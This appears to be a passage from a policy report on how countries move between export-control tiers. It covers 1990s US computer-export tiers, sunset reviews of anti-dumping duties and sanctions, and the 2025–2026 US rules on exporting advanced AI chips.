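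Cambodia left group D:5 mainly for political reasons. The State Department lifted its arms embargo in November 2025, citing Cambodia's pursuit of peace and renewed cooperation on defence and crime. Because D:5 follows the embargo list automatically, the move took effect at once, three months before the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected its table. The Bureau's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) predicts about 100 more licence applications a year, presumably because exporters now have some hope of approval.

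Hong Kong lost its separate status within months because of a decision made in Beijing. In May 2020 China announced a national security law for the territory, and on 30 June the US Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the licence exceptions that set Hong Kong apart from the mainland. In December it began treating Hong Kong as part of China for nearly all export control purposes. The Bureau's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) argues that the loss of autonomy made diversion to the mainland more likely, but acknowledges that Hong Kong still ran separate customs and export control systems. Better enforcement by Hong Kong officials probably could not have saved its status.

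A promise from the president does not guarantee promotion either. In February 2026 Donald Trump told Vietnam's leader, To Lam, that he would work to remove the country from restricted lists, according to Reuters' *Trump meets Vietnam leader, vows to remove Hanoi from restricted lists* (2026). *Party General Secretary To Lam meets US President Donald Trump*, from Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, identified the lists as D:1 to D:3. Six months later, the Bureau's table still had Vietnam in Group D.

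These cases suggest that good export controls help a country's case for promotion but seldom decide it. Strategic alignment can make up for missing memberships, as it did for the UAE. A government outside the favoured groups would struggle to tell from this record which reforms would be enough for promotion.

### Four tiers for computers

The United States used a more explicit ranking of countries for computer exports in the 1990s, when it worried that other countries would use computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 the government set the general limit for exports without a licence at 1,500 MTOPS. In January 1996 it introduced four tiers of countries with different limits.

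| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Africa, much of South-East Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, and above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Always, and officials normally refused |

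*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists three criteria for placing a country: its support for agreements against weapons proliferation, its relations with the United States, and the risk of diversion. The criteria resemble the reasons for the later Country Group decisions and, like them, set no score that a country had to reach.

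The weak point in Tier 3 was the range between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, where exporters could sell computers to civilian buyers without a licence but had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Two failures came to light in 1997. Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, had obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licence. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In China, a Sun Microsystems computer sold through a distributor in Hong Kong was found at a military research institute in Changsha. It went back to the United States that November.

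Congress responded the same month with a law that tightened the rules for Tier 3. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, and if a reviewing department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The government also had to check the computers after delivery. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections, although some involved machines that were no longer advanced enough to control.

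The law also slowed promotion. The president had to notify Congress 120 days before moving a country out of Tier 3, which Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. To raise the computer speed that triggered the notice requirement for exporters, the president had to send Congress a written justification and wait six months. If Congress did nothing in that time, the change went ahead.

### A few promotions, then a whole tier

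In July 1999 the Clinton administration moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland from Tier 2 to Tier 1. The last three had joined NATO that March, so alignment was probably a factor for them too. Romania rose from Tier 3 to Tier 2 in 2000, and Lithuania went from Tier 3 to Tier 1 in 2001. But Tier 3 grew overall, from 50 countries in 1996 to 52 by the end of 2000.

Most countries gained better access because the limits rose:

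| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers | Tier 3 limit, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Tier 2 joins Tier 1 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In January 2001, days before leaving office, President Bill Clinton moved every country in Tier 2 to Tier 1. The Tier 3 limit tripled at the same time. China and Russia stayed in Tier 3, but they could now buy, without a licence, computers almost twice as powerful as those Tier 2 countries could have bought five months earlier.

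### Did the countries change, or the computers?

In 1998 the limits could still be defended on technical grounds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) that Tier 3 countries had no unrestricted foreign source of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. It also found that American companies dominated the market and reported losing no Tier 3 sales to foreign competitors. China and India were making small numbers of machines at around 2,000 MTOPS, and one official thought Russia had never built anything faster.

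GAO also complained that the government had set the 1996 limits without first assessing the military advantage that particular countries might gain. The Commerce Department replied that looking for foreign suppliers was a Cold War approach that made little sense in a global market, and that many military tasks needed only ordinary computers. GAO pointed out that the Defense Department considered high-performance computing important for modern warfare.

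Two years later, buyers could get around the limits by linking ordinary machines into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the Tier 3 limit for a single computer was 28,000. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, had already built a cluster. The government limited the speed of each computer but could not stop a buyer from combining many that fell below the limit. AI developers also link large numbers of chips, so a limit on each chip's performance would have the same weakness unless the regime also limited their total performance.

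Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would normally automate. GAO mainly complained that the government had not examined the problem. In reports to Congress in 2000, the president justified higher limits by comparing single computers, left out clusters and covered only some of the possible military uses.

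The 85,000 MTOPS limit came a month after GAO's report and was above the speed of the fastest clusters the report had described. Clinton said that he favoured ending the controls altogether because they lacked a meaningful standard, but that the 1997 law required him to keep them. The next increase followed the market as closely. In 2002 the Tier 3 limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004, new desktop computers typically ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the original civilian limit of 7,000 would have covered many of them.

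The few individual promotions may have rewarded changes in those countries or in their alliances. The mass promotion of 2001 did not reward such changes, since governments with very different records moved up on the same day. It happened mainly because of faster computers and clusters. Commercial pressure probably contributed too, since the United States had begun to loosen the limits while its companies still faced little foreign competition.

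Tier 3 remained in place despite the same technology. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements. The regulations still had computer tiers in December 2020, almost 20 years after a president had called for an end to the controls, when the United States moved Hong Kong from Tier 1 to Tier 3.

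## Do sunset clauses and sunset reviews end restrictions?

The American computer tiers had no end date, and two of the four remained in place for years after ordinary machines exceeded their original limits. An end date might not have changed that. Some restrictions end on their set date, but governments have renewed others for more than 30 years, and American export controls continued after the law behind them expired. The outcome depends largely on who must act to keep a restriction in force and whether they have a reason to.

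### Five years, unless dumping would return

Anti-dumping duties provide the best evidence, because there are hundreds of them and Article 11.3 of the WTO's anti-dumping agreement makes each one subject to a sunset review every five years. To keep a duty, the importing country's authorities have to predict what exporters would do without it. The duty stays in force while they decide.

In the United States, two agencies make this prediction. The Commerce Department judges whether dumping would return, and the independent US International Trade Commission (USITC) judges whether the dumping would injure American producers. The duty continues only if both answer yes, according to the USITC's *Sunset Reviews*. The same rule applies to duties that offset foreign subsidies.

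Commerce opens each review without waiting for a request. If no domestic producer says within 15 days that it will take part, Commerce revokes the duty automatically, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Department Starts Five-Year Reviews on Trade Duties* (2026). Otherwise the USITC asks both sides for information. It holds a full review with questionnaires and a hearing if enough of them respond, and usually a shorter "expedited" review if not.

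In the EU, a duty lapses unless European producers ask for a review and supply evidence that dumping would return.

### How often reviewers renew

Reviews now nearly always end in renewal. In 2023 the USITC completed 116 sunset reviews and 115 duties continued, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement Efforts Saw Mixed Results in 2023*. That count may leave out duties that ended because no producer responded. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) records 74 renewals and two terminations after EU reviews between 2020 and 2024. In 2024 two more duties, on Chinese chamois leather and tungsten electrodes, lapsed without a review.

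Renewal used to be less certain. An early count in the Cato Institute's *Shell Games and Fortune Tellers* found that the EU had revoked 36 of the 82 duties it reviewed. The USITC's *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (2008) covers the first decade of American reviews:

| Reviews begun | Orders decided | Ended: no domestic response | Ended later in the process | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older orders, first round, 1998–99 | 309 | 76 | 70 | 163 (53%) |
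| Older orders, second round, 2004–06 | 150 | 26 | 43 | 81 (54%) |
| Newer orders, 2000–08 | 210 | 24 | 45 | 141 (67%) |

Overall, 58% of these orders continued. Of the 284 that ended, 126 ended because no American producer tried to keep them. The 2023 figure may exclude such cases. Excluding them here raises the renewal rate to 71%, still far below 99%. The early reviews may have ended many old duties that few companies still cared about.

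Foreign participation also seems to matter. The USITC ended 34% of the duties it decided after a full review, but only five of the 118 it decided after an expedited one. Exporters probably participate most where they expect to win, so participation can't explain the whole gap. *An Econometric Analysis of U.S. Antidumping Sunset Review Decisions* (Moore, 2006) is a more formal study of what drives these decisions.

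The five-year rule made a difference when it was new. *Antidumping Sunset Reviews*, by Cadot, de Melo and Tumurchudur, compares revocations across countries that used anti-dumping duties between 1979 and 2005. Reaching the five-year mark raised the propensity to revoke a duty by 0–2% before the WTO rule took effect in 1995, and by 45% afterwards. Duties under the new rule also had shorter lives on average. The three economists qualified how far governments had complied after a further test that compared changes over time between groups, and their subtitle calls the reach of the rules "uneven".

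### The average life of a renewable measure

A little arithmetic shows what a renewal rate means in years. Suppose a measure comes up for review every T years and has the same chance r of renewal each time. It certainly lasts one term, has a chance r of a second, r² of a third, and so on. The expected number of terms is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r), so the measure's mean life is

T / (1 − r).

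With five-year terms and an 80% chance of renewal, the mean life is 5/0.2 = 25 years. The recorded rates give very different answers:

| Renewal record | Rate | Mean life |
|---|---|---|
| US orders due for review, 1998–2008 | 58% | 12 years |
| EU duties in 2024, counting those that lapsed unreviewed | 11 of 13 | 33 years |
| EU reviews, 2020–2024 | 74 of 76 | 190 years |
| US reviews, 2023 | 115 of 116 | 580 years |

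The 580-year figure means that, at the 2023 rate, reviews alone would almost never end a duty. Duties are unlikely to last that long, because industries die and governments change their rules. The EU figure of 33 years is more plausible, but it comes from a single year with 13 decisions.

The formula also assumes that every measure has the same chance of renewal. If half of all duties have a 30% chance and half have a 90% chance, the average at the first review is 60%, and the formula gives a mean life of 12.5 years. The true mean is almost 29 years, because the second group lasts 50 years on average. Some measures can therefore be nearly permanent even when the overall renewal rate is unremarkable.

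Some real duties belong to such a group. The EU has imposed a duty on Chinese bicycles since 1993 and later extended it to bicycles shipped from seven other countries, including Cambodia and Tunisia. It opened its investigation into Chinese tungsten carbide in December 1988. The resulting duty was last renewed in 2023 and was still in force in March 2026, as the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *European Union* (2026) shows.

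Reviews also add time. *How Long are Five Years?* (2026) examines the 21 jurisdictions that have imposed more than 50 anti-dumping duties, and finds that most start the next five-year term only when the review ends. The EU imposed a duty on Chinese corrosion-resistant steel in February 2018 and opened a review five years later. The review ended in March 2024, so the first term lasted just over six years. If 80% of duties are renewed at each review, terms of that length raise a duty's mean life from 25 years to about 30.

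### A test that exporters can hardly pass

The US Commerce Department found that dumping was unlikely to return in only eight of the more than 500 cases decided between 1998 and 2008 in which domestic producers had responded. This is partly because its policy is normally to predict further dumping if dumping continued while the duty was in force, if the exporter stopped shipping, or if dumping stopped but imports fell sharply. To avoid that prediction, an exporter normally has to keep selling in volume at fair prices while paying the duty.

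In *United States – Anti-Dumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods (OCTG) from Mexico*, Bown and Wauters describe a Mexican pipe maker that stopped exporting and so had a dumping margin of zero. The US Commerce Department still found that dumping would probably recur. In the EU's steel case, Chinese imports had almost disappeared and no Chinese producer cooperated, so the Commission had to rely on other evidence for its prediction.

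Japan challenged the American approach at the WTO and lost. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in a submission that Article 11.3 presumes that a duty will end and requires evidence that dumping is likely. It said Commerce's rules reversed this by asking exporters to show that dumping was *not* likely. After a similar dispute over pipes from Argentina, Grossman and Wauters (2008), in *United States – Sunset Reviews of Anti-Dumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods from Argentina*, concluded that the WTO's rulings had left sunset reviews "virtually meaningless".

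A published *Comment* on their article defends the reviewers on one point, that changes in an exporter's trade while a duty is in force do not guarantee that it will behave the same way afterwards. The same is true of export controls. If a country has imported few restricted chips and diverted none, the controls may have worked or the country may never have been a risk. The record would look the same either way, so a reviewer who must predict future behaviour can always find a reason to renew.

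### China's terms of entry

When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it accepted several terms that applied to no other large member, and most had written end dates. One term let other governments restrict a surge of Chinese goods if it caused "market disruption", an easier test to meet than the serious injury that ordinary safeguards require. The United States used this power in 2009 to put tariffs of up to 35% on Chinese tyres. The power expired after 12 years, in December 2013, and no government could extend it alone because that would have required changing the agreement. China also underwent yearly compliance reviews for eight years and a final one in the tenth.

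A provision on price comparison caused more trouble. Authorities normally measure dumping by comparing an export price with the exporter's home price. Unless Chinese producers could show that market conditions prevailed in their industry, China's accession protocol let authorities use prices or costs from another country instead, which often produced a higher duty. The subparagraph containing this rule expired after 15 years, on 11 December 2016, but the rest of the section remained.

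China argued that other members now had to use Chinese prices. The EU and the United States replied that only one subparagraph had expired, and that they could still reject prices distorted by the state. China opened WTO cases against both the day after the subparagraph expired. It pursued the case against the EU, DS516, until June 2019, when it asked the panel to suspend its work. The panel's authority lapsed a year later without a published ruling.

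Meanwhile the EU had changed its law, and since December 2017 it has been able to set aside domestic prices in any country where it finds "significant distortions". The new test no longer singles out China, but the EU still substitutes costs from other countries. In 2024 the European Commission used Brazilian costs to calculate duties on Chinese flame retardants, and Mexican costs in its review of corrosion-resistant steel.

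Both provisions had definite end dates. The safeguard ended cleanly because the whole power expired at once and governments had no other way to single out China on such easy terms. In the price dispute, the negotiators had set an end date for one rule without agreeing on what would replace it.

### Sanctions with and without an end date

The UN Security Council imposed a broad trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990 without an end date. Lifting it required a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this power to block the end of a measure the "reverse veto". By the late 1990s, France, Russia and China wanted to relax the embargo, but the United States and Britain could keep it in force. It lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the Iraqi government.

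In May 2000 the Council imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. The two countries signed a peace agreement that December, and the embargo lapsed on schedule.

Two Russian vetoes show how much it matters whether a measure expires by default. In August 2023 Russia blocked the renewal of sanctions on people accused of obstructing peace in Mali, and the sanctions ended that month. In March 2024 it blocked the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel had to close, which weakened enforcement, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date.

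The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia date from 2014 and expire every six months unless every member government agrees to renew them. The members had renewed them more than 20 times by the end of 2025. A measure with a short term can still last a long time if renewal is nearly certain. By the formula above, a six-month measure with a 98% chance of renewal lasts 25 years on average, the same as a five-year measure with an 80% chance.

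But the renewal dates gave individual governments leverage. Hungary held up a renewal in January 2025 until it received assurances about energy supplies. In March, the EU removed several people from its sanctions list after Hungary threatened to block the whole list. That December, the EU protected its largest measure from this risk by freezing about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets without a six-month limit. It used a treaty article that required only a qualified majority, so Hungary could not block the decision.

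### Snapback and the Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 combined an end date with a way to restore sanctions before that date. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted most UN sanctions in January 2016. On 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, the Council was to close Iran's nuclear case and give up its option to restore the old sanctions.

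Until then, any participant in the deal could start the snapback procedure by notifying the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. If the Council did not adopt a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they returned automatically.

Russia or China could normally have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Under snapback, the Council instead voted on continuing sanctions relief, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Western governments wanted this because they were giving up sanctions that Russia and China might never approve again.

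The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members said it was no longer a participant because it had left the deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed full inspections and talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to veto it. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, 20 days before the termination date.

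Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid and declared in October that the deal's resolution had expired as planned. Governments disagree about whether the sanctions legally exist. The approaching expiry date probably led the three European governments to trigger the snapback sooner, since they would have lost their leverage by waiting.

Snapback made it easier for sceptical governments to grant Iran the original sanctions relief, but it also made that relief less secure. The EU's proposed safeguards against backsliding would have a similar effect on membership for the next countries to join.

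### A law that expired and controls that didn't

The US Export Administration Act of 1979 authorised controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, but only until a set date. It lapsed in August 1994 because Congress could not agree on a replacement. Congress revived it in November 2000, but only until August 2001. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, until August 2018.

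Each time the act lapsed, the president declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Emergency powers were the legal basis for American export controls for about 23 of the 24 years between 1994 and 2018. The government introduced the four computer tiers during the first lapse. Enforcement weakened somewhat, because the emergency law at first carried lower fines and gave export control agents fewer police powers.

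A national emergency also expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed this one every year. The lapse therefore moved the decision from a divided Congress to presidents who wanted the controls to continue. The 2018 act has no expiry date, so export controls no longer need yearly renewal.

### Which sunsets end anything?

An end date is most effective when the party that wants the restriction cannot renew it alone. Russia could end the Mali sanctions because renewal required its consent, and China's special safeguard ended because extending it would have required the agreement of other WTO members, including China. In anti-dumping cases, the importing country's own officials decide whether to renew, under pressure from the producers they protect. An end date still works well when those producers lose interest, as it did for the 126 American duties that nobody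 defended.

A limit on renewals can also end restrictions. American safeguards, which are temporary restrictions on surging imports, may last four years at first and eight at most, according to the USITC's *Year in Trade, 2024*. Tariffs on large washing machines ended under this system in February 2023. But a government can replace a measure that has reached its limit. The EU's steel safeguard could not run beyond June 2026, and in October 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with smaller quotas and a 50% duty on imports above them.

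Congressional inaction has had opposite effects on two American programmes. Aid for workers who had lost their jobs to imports expired in June 2022 when Congress failed to renew it, and by March 2025 petitions covering about 192,000 workers were pending because officials had no authority to decide them. Export controls survived similar inaction because the president could use another law. A sunset clause is therefore weak if it leaves a substitute power available. It is also weak if the rules favour extension. In 1995, every option before the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prolonged it. The poorest WTO members have a deadline for applying patent rules, but the responsible WTO council must extend it if they make a reasoned request.

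A sunset clause may be working even if the measure is frequently renewed, because the measure may still be necessary. Producers have little reason to pay lawyers to defend a useless duty, so the cases that reach a full decision are probably stronger than average. The threat behind a security restriction may also last longer than expected, in which case ending the restriction would be a mistake.

Evidence about what happens after a restriction ends could help distinguish necessary renewals from habitual ones, but it is scarce. In *The Enforcement and Revocation Dynamics of Five-Year Reviews in Agricultural Trade*, Chen and Steinbach (2025) followed American farm and food imports from 1998 to 2019. They detected no change in imports from the decision itself to revoke or continue a duty, although imports did respond to the size of the duty removed. This suggests that ending small duties did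 little harm to American producers. The study cannot show what would have happened if officials had revoked the duties they kept, which may have been the ones that mattered most.

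## What way up did the AI chip rules of 2025 and 2026 offer?

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025, let a middle-tier country double its allocation of advanced chips but gave it no way to apply for the top tier. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. Over the next year and a half, the Gulf states got much better access by negotiating directly with Washington. In November 2026 the department formally withdrew the rule and placed five countries under a new licence requirement.

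### Eighteen partners and two grounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement by different amounts for different countries:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured list | The United States and 18 partners | Usually no licence, if the buyer certified how it would use the chips |
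| Middle tier | Everyone else | Licences normally granted up to a national allocation, then refused |
| Arms-embargoed group | Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia, plus Macau | Licences normally refused |

The 18 partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The licence exemption covered only companies whose ultimate parent was also based in a favoured country.

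The Bureau gave two grounds for choosing these partners. Their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion, and they had an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. A government can work towards the first ground by passing and enforcing export control laws. The second depends on its industry and on what Washington considers a shared interest. The rule included no way to measure either ground. Later in the document, the Bureau instead described the second as an ecosystem likely to bring significant economic benefits.

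The list also departed from the Bureau's existing ranking of countries. It left out 20 of the 37 countries then in A:5, the most favoured Country Group, including Poland, Switzerland and India. India's promotion to A:5 in 2018 did not entitle it to a place. The list did include Taiwan, which was in the second-ranked group, A:6.

The rule had no procedure for a government to apply for the favoured list and no schedule for reviewing who belonged on it. The Bureau promised to review the chip allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Anyone, including excluded governments, could send comments until 15 May 2025.

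### More chips without changing tier

Every middle-tier country received the same allocation for 2025 to 2027 combined, 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPP measures a chip's speed and also reflects the length of the numbers it handles. India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same allocation as Malta, with about half a million.

There were four ways to get chips beyond this allocation. The figures below are converted into H100s.

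| Route | Who could start it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | An exporter | About 1,700 chips a year for each buyer, without a licence |
| Government assurances | The US government, or a company applying for a licence | Up to double the national allocation, or about 100,000 chips |
| National validated end user | A company from outside the arms-embargoed group | About 40,000 chips in one country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
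| Universal validated end user | A company based in a favoured country | Data centres in most of the world, with up to 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-tier country |

A country could change its own position only through government assurances, which committed it to protecting chips in line with American security interests. If Washington found the assurances "appropriate", the Bureau would add the country to a second list and could raise its allocation by up to 100%. The rule did not define "appropriate" or include a procedure for offering assurances. American officials could open talks, or a company that wanted more chips could use its licence application to name foreign officials to contact. The Bureau published the second list with no countries on it and abandoned the rule before adding any.

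Even with a doubled allocation, a country would have stayed in the middle tier, under a cap that the 18 partners did not face.

The route for companies was much more generous. By 2027, one national validated end user could have held more than three times as many chips in a country as the country's government could secure through assurances. Those chips did not count against the national allocation, and several such companies could operate in the same country. The Bureau set their limits to stay about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need, so an approved company could get close to the frontier of AI development without reaching it.

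The requirements for companies were also clearer. They needed a credible plan or record on security and human rights, and could have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence users. They had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Applicants for national status also had to list their customers and explain how they would verify that the chips stayed in the country. A refusal carried no penalty, since the company could still apply for ordinary licences.

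Still, the Bureau could add requirements depending on the location, and seek assurances from the host government before approving a company. A country could also host a lot of computing power owned by companies approved in Washington and still rank below its neighbours. That might satisfy a government that mainly wanted investment, but not one that wanted recognition as a trusted partner.

The allocations ended in 2027, but the tiers had no end date. The Bureau declined to set allocations for later years because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were changing. It wrote that its licensing policies would continue unless the regulations changed.

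### What excluded partners objected to

The rule put ten European Union members on the favoured list and left 17 off it. The day the rule came out, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government said it could not understand why Washington had left out a close ally, and pressed the incoming Trump administration to change the decision. Switzerland also raised its exclusion with American officials.

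The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association expected the cap to have little effect at first, but warned that it could delay or shrink data centres planned for hundreds of thousands of chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued on behalf of American sellers that February. He wrote that customers in middle-tier countries were worried about whether they could rely on American supply, and proposed removing the caps while keeping the security standards.

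These objections mostly concerned the countries' placement and the size of the cap. The European commissioners argued that EU members posed no risk, but did not reject the idea of ranking countries by risk. The lack of a path upwards received less attention, though Poland's lobbying shows its effect. With no test to meet, a government could only ask for a political decision.

With a published test, Poland would have known what it supposedly lacked. It might still have complained, since a government that thinks it already belongs in the top tier may resent having to qualify. The question was never settled, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

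### Deals in place of tiers

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The new administration also wanted American companies to sell more technology abroad, so resentment of the tiers was probably only one of its reasons.

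The department promised a replacement but did not publish one. The old rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts were still valid.

Meanwhile, the United States negotiated with individual governments. President Trump visited the Gulf the week the department dropped the rule, and announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), both of which had been in the middle tier. The UAE plan included a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, a preliminary agreement would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies. That annual limit was ten times the 2025 rule's three-year allocation for a middle-tier country.

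In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. But the Commerce Department did not authorise chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, until November 2025. Each company could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

These deals gave the Gulf states a larger improvement than anything the 2025 rule offered a government, and the UAE later rose to Country Group A:5. But few other countries could follow the same path, because few have the UAE's cheap energy, money to invest and military value to Washington.

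In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have based its requirements on the size of a purchase instead of a list of favoured countries. Press reports described a light review for small orders and assurances from the buyer's government for larger ones. For orders of about 200,000 chips or more, the department was considering requiring security commitments or investment in American AI. It withdrew the draft before publishing it.

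That approach would have avoided telling governments that they belonged to a second tier. Every buyer would have faced the same scale, and a country could have moved along it one purchase at a time. But only rich countries could have met the conditions for the largest orders, so the scale might have created its own hierarchy.

### Five countries and a missing exit

The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the 2025 tiers with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule removed the worldwide licence requirement and the favoured list. It restored an older licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explains, and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

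Poland, Switzerland and India are in neither set, so most buyers there no longer face a licence requirement based on their country. This happened because the tier the three countries had complained about disappeared, as Tier 2 of the American computer controls had in 2001, and not because they passed a test or won an appeal.

The Bureau chose the five countries because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but its summary of the rule does not explain how it measures normal risk. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining why it groups Brazil with four South-East Asian hubs. It suggests that the most likely reason is a large data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, planned by TikTok, which was founded by the Chinese company ByteDance. If that guess is right, Brazil's placement depends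 partly on one company's project, and better customs checks would not change that.

The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau's summary includes no procedure for removing a country, no test a country could pass to get off the list and no date for reviewing the list. The Bureau could still remove a country by amending the regulations, but the five governments have nothing like the numbered action plan that a country on the financial-crime grey list receives.

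The summary gives more detail about how a country's position could get worse. Besides a downgrade, a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, and the companies involved could lose access to American goods. These threats may encourage enforcement, but a government that already enforces its rules well gets no promise of better treatment from them.

A listed government will also find it harder than usual to tell whom it must persuade. In its official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Bureau is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule afterwards, so the five governments have one formal opportunity to ask for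 a test.

### American owners and remote users

The licence requirement for the five countries exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can equip its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The 2025 rule also favoured American companies, but it let a Malaysian company apply for validated status. A local company can't earn the new exemption by improving its security, because the exemption depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is based.

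The security argument for this distinction is that American officials can more easily investigate and punish American companies than foreign ones. But the five governments could see the rule as commercial protection, especially if they want their own companies to build data centres.

The rule's other main control applies to data centres everywhere. American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in the arms-embargoed group with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.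 The control does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on social media.

This control targets a specific use of chips, so it creates no lower tier of host countries. If it works, it should weaken the case for singling out five host countries. But it would not stop smugglers from moving the chips themselves, so the separate licence requirement could still be useful.

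### How the five governments responded

The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Earlier in the year, officials in Indonesia had raided its subsidiary there at the request of American investigators and found server racks without the expected chips.

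Singapore's government said within a day that it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that the government was studying the details of the rule and discussing them with American officials and affected companies. Indonesia also said it was reviewing the rule, and asked its data centre industry about the likely effects.

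Thailand came closest to accepting the Bureau's reasoning. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to become a hub for sending American chips on to China and would examine companies more closely, especially data centres. Three days before the announcement, Malaysia had begun checking with customs officials whether any imported chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether this was legal.

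Ang reports no government attacking the hierarchy or threatening to ignore it. This may be because in the new rule the United States accuses these countries of a specific problem they can try to fix, whereas its 2025 rule ranked most of the world below 18 partners. But the governments' statements all came within days of the announcement, and governments that need American chips have good reason to be polite. They seem willing to cooperate for now, but it is too early to tell whether that will last if the licences become slow or costly.

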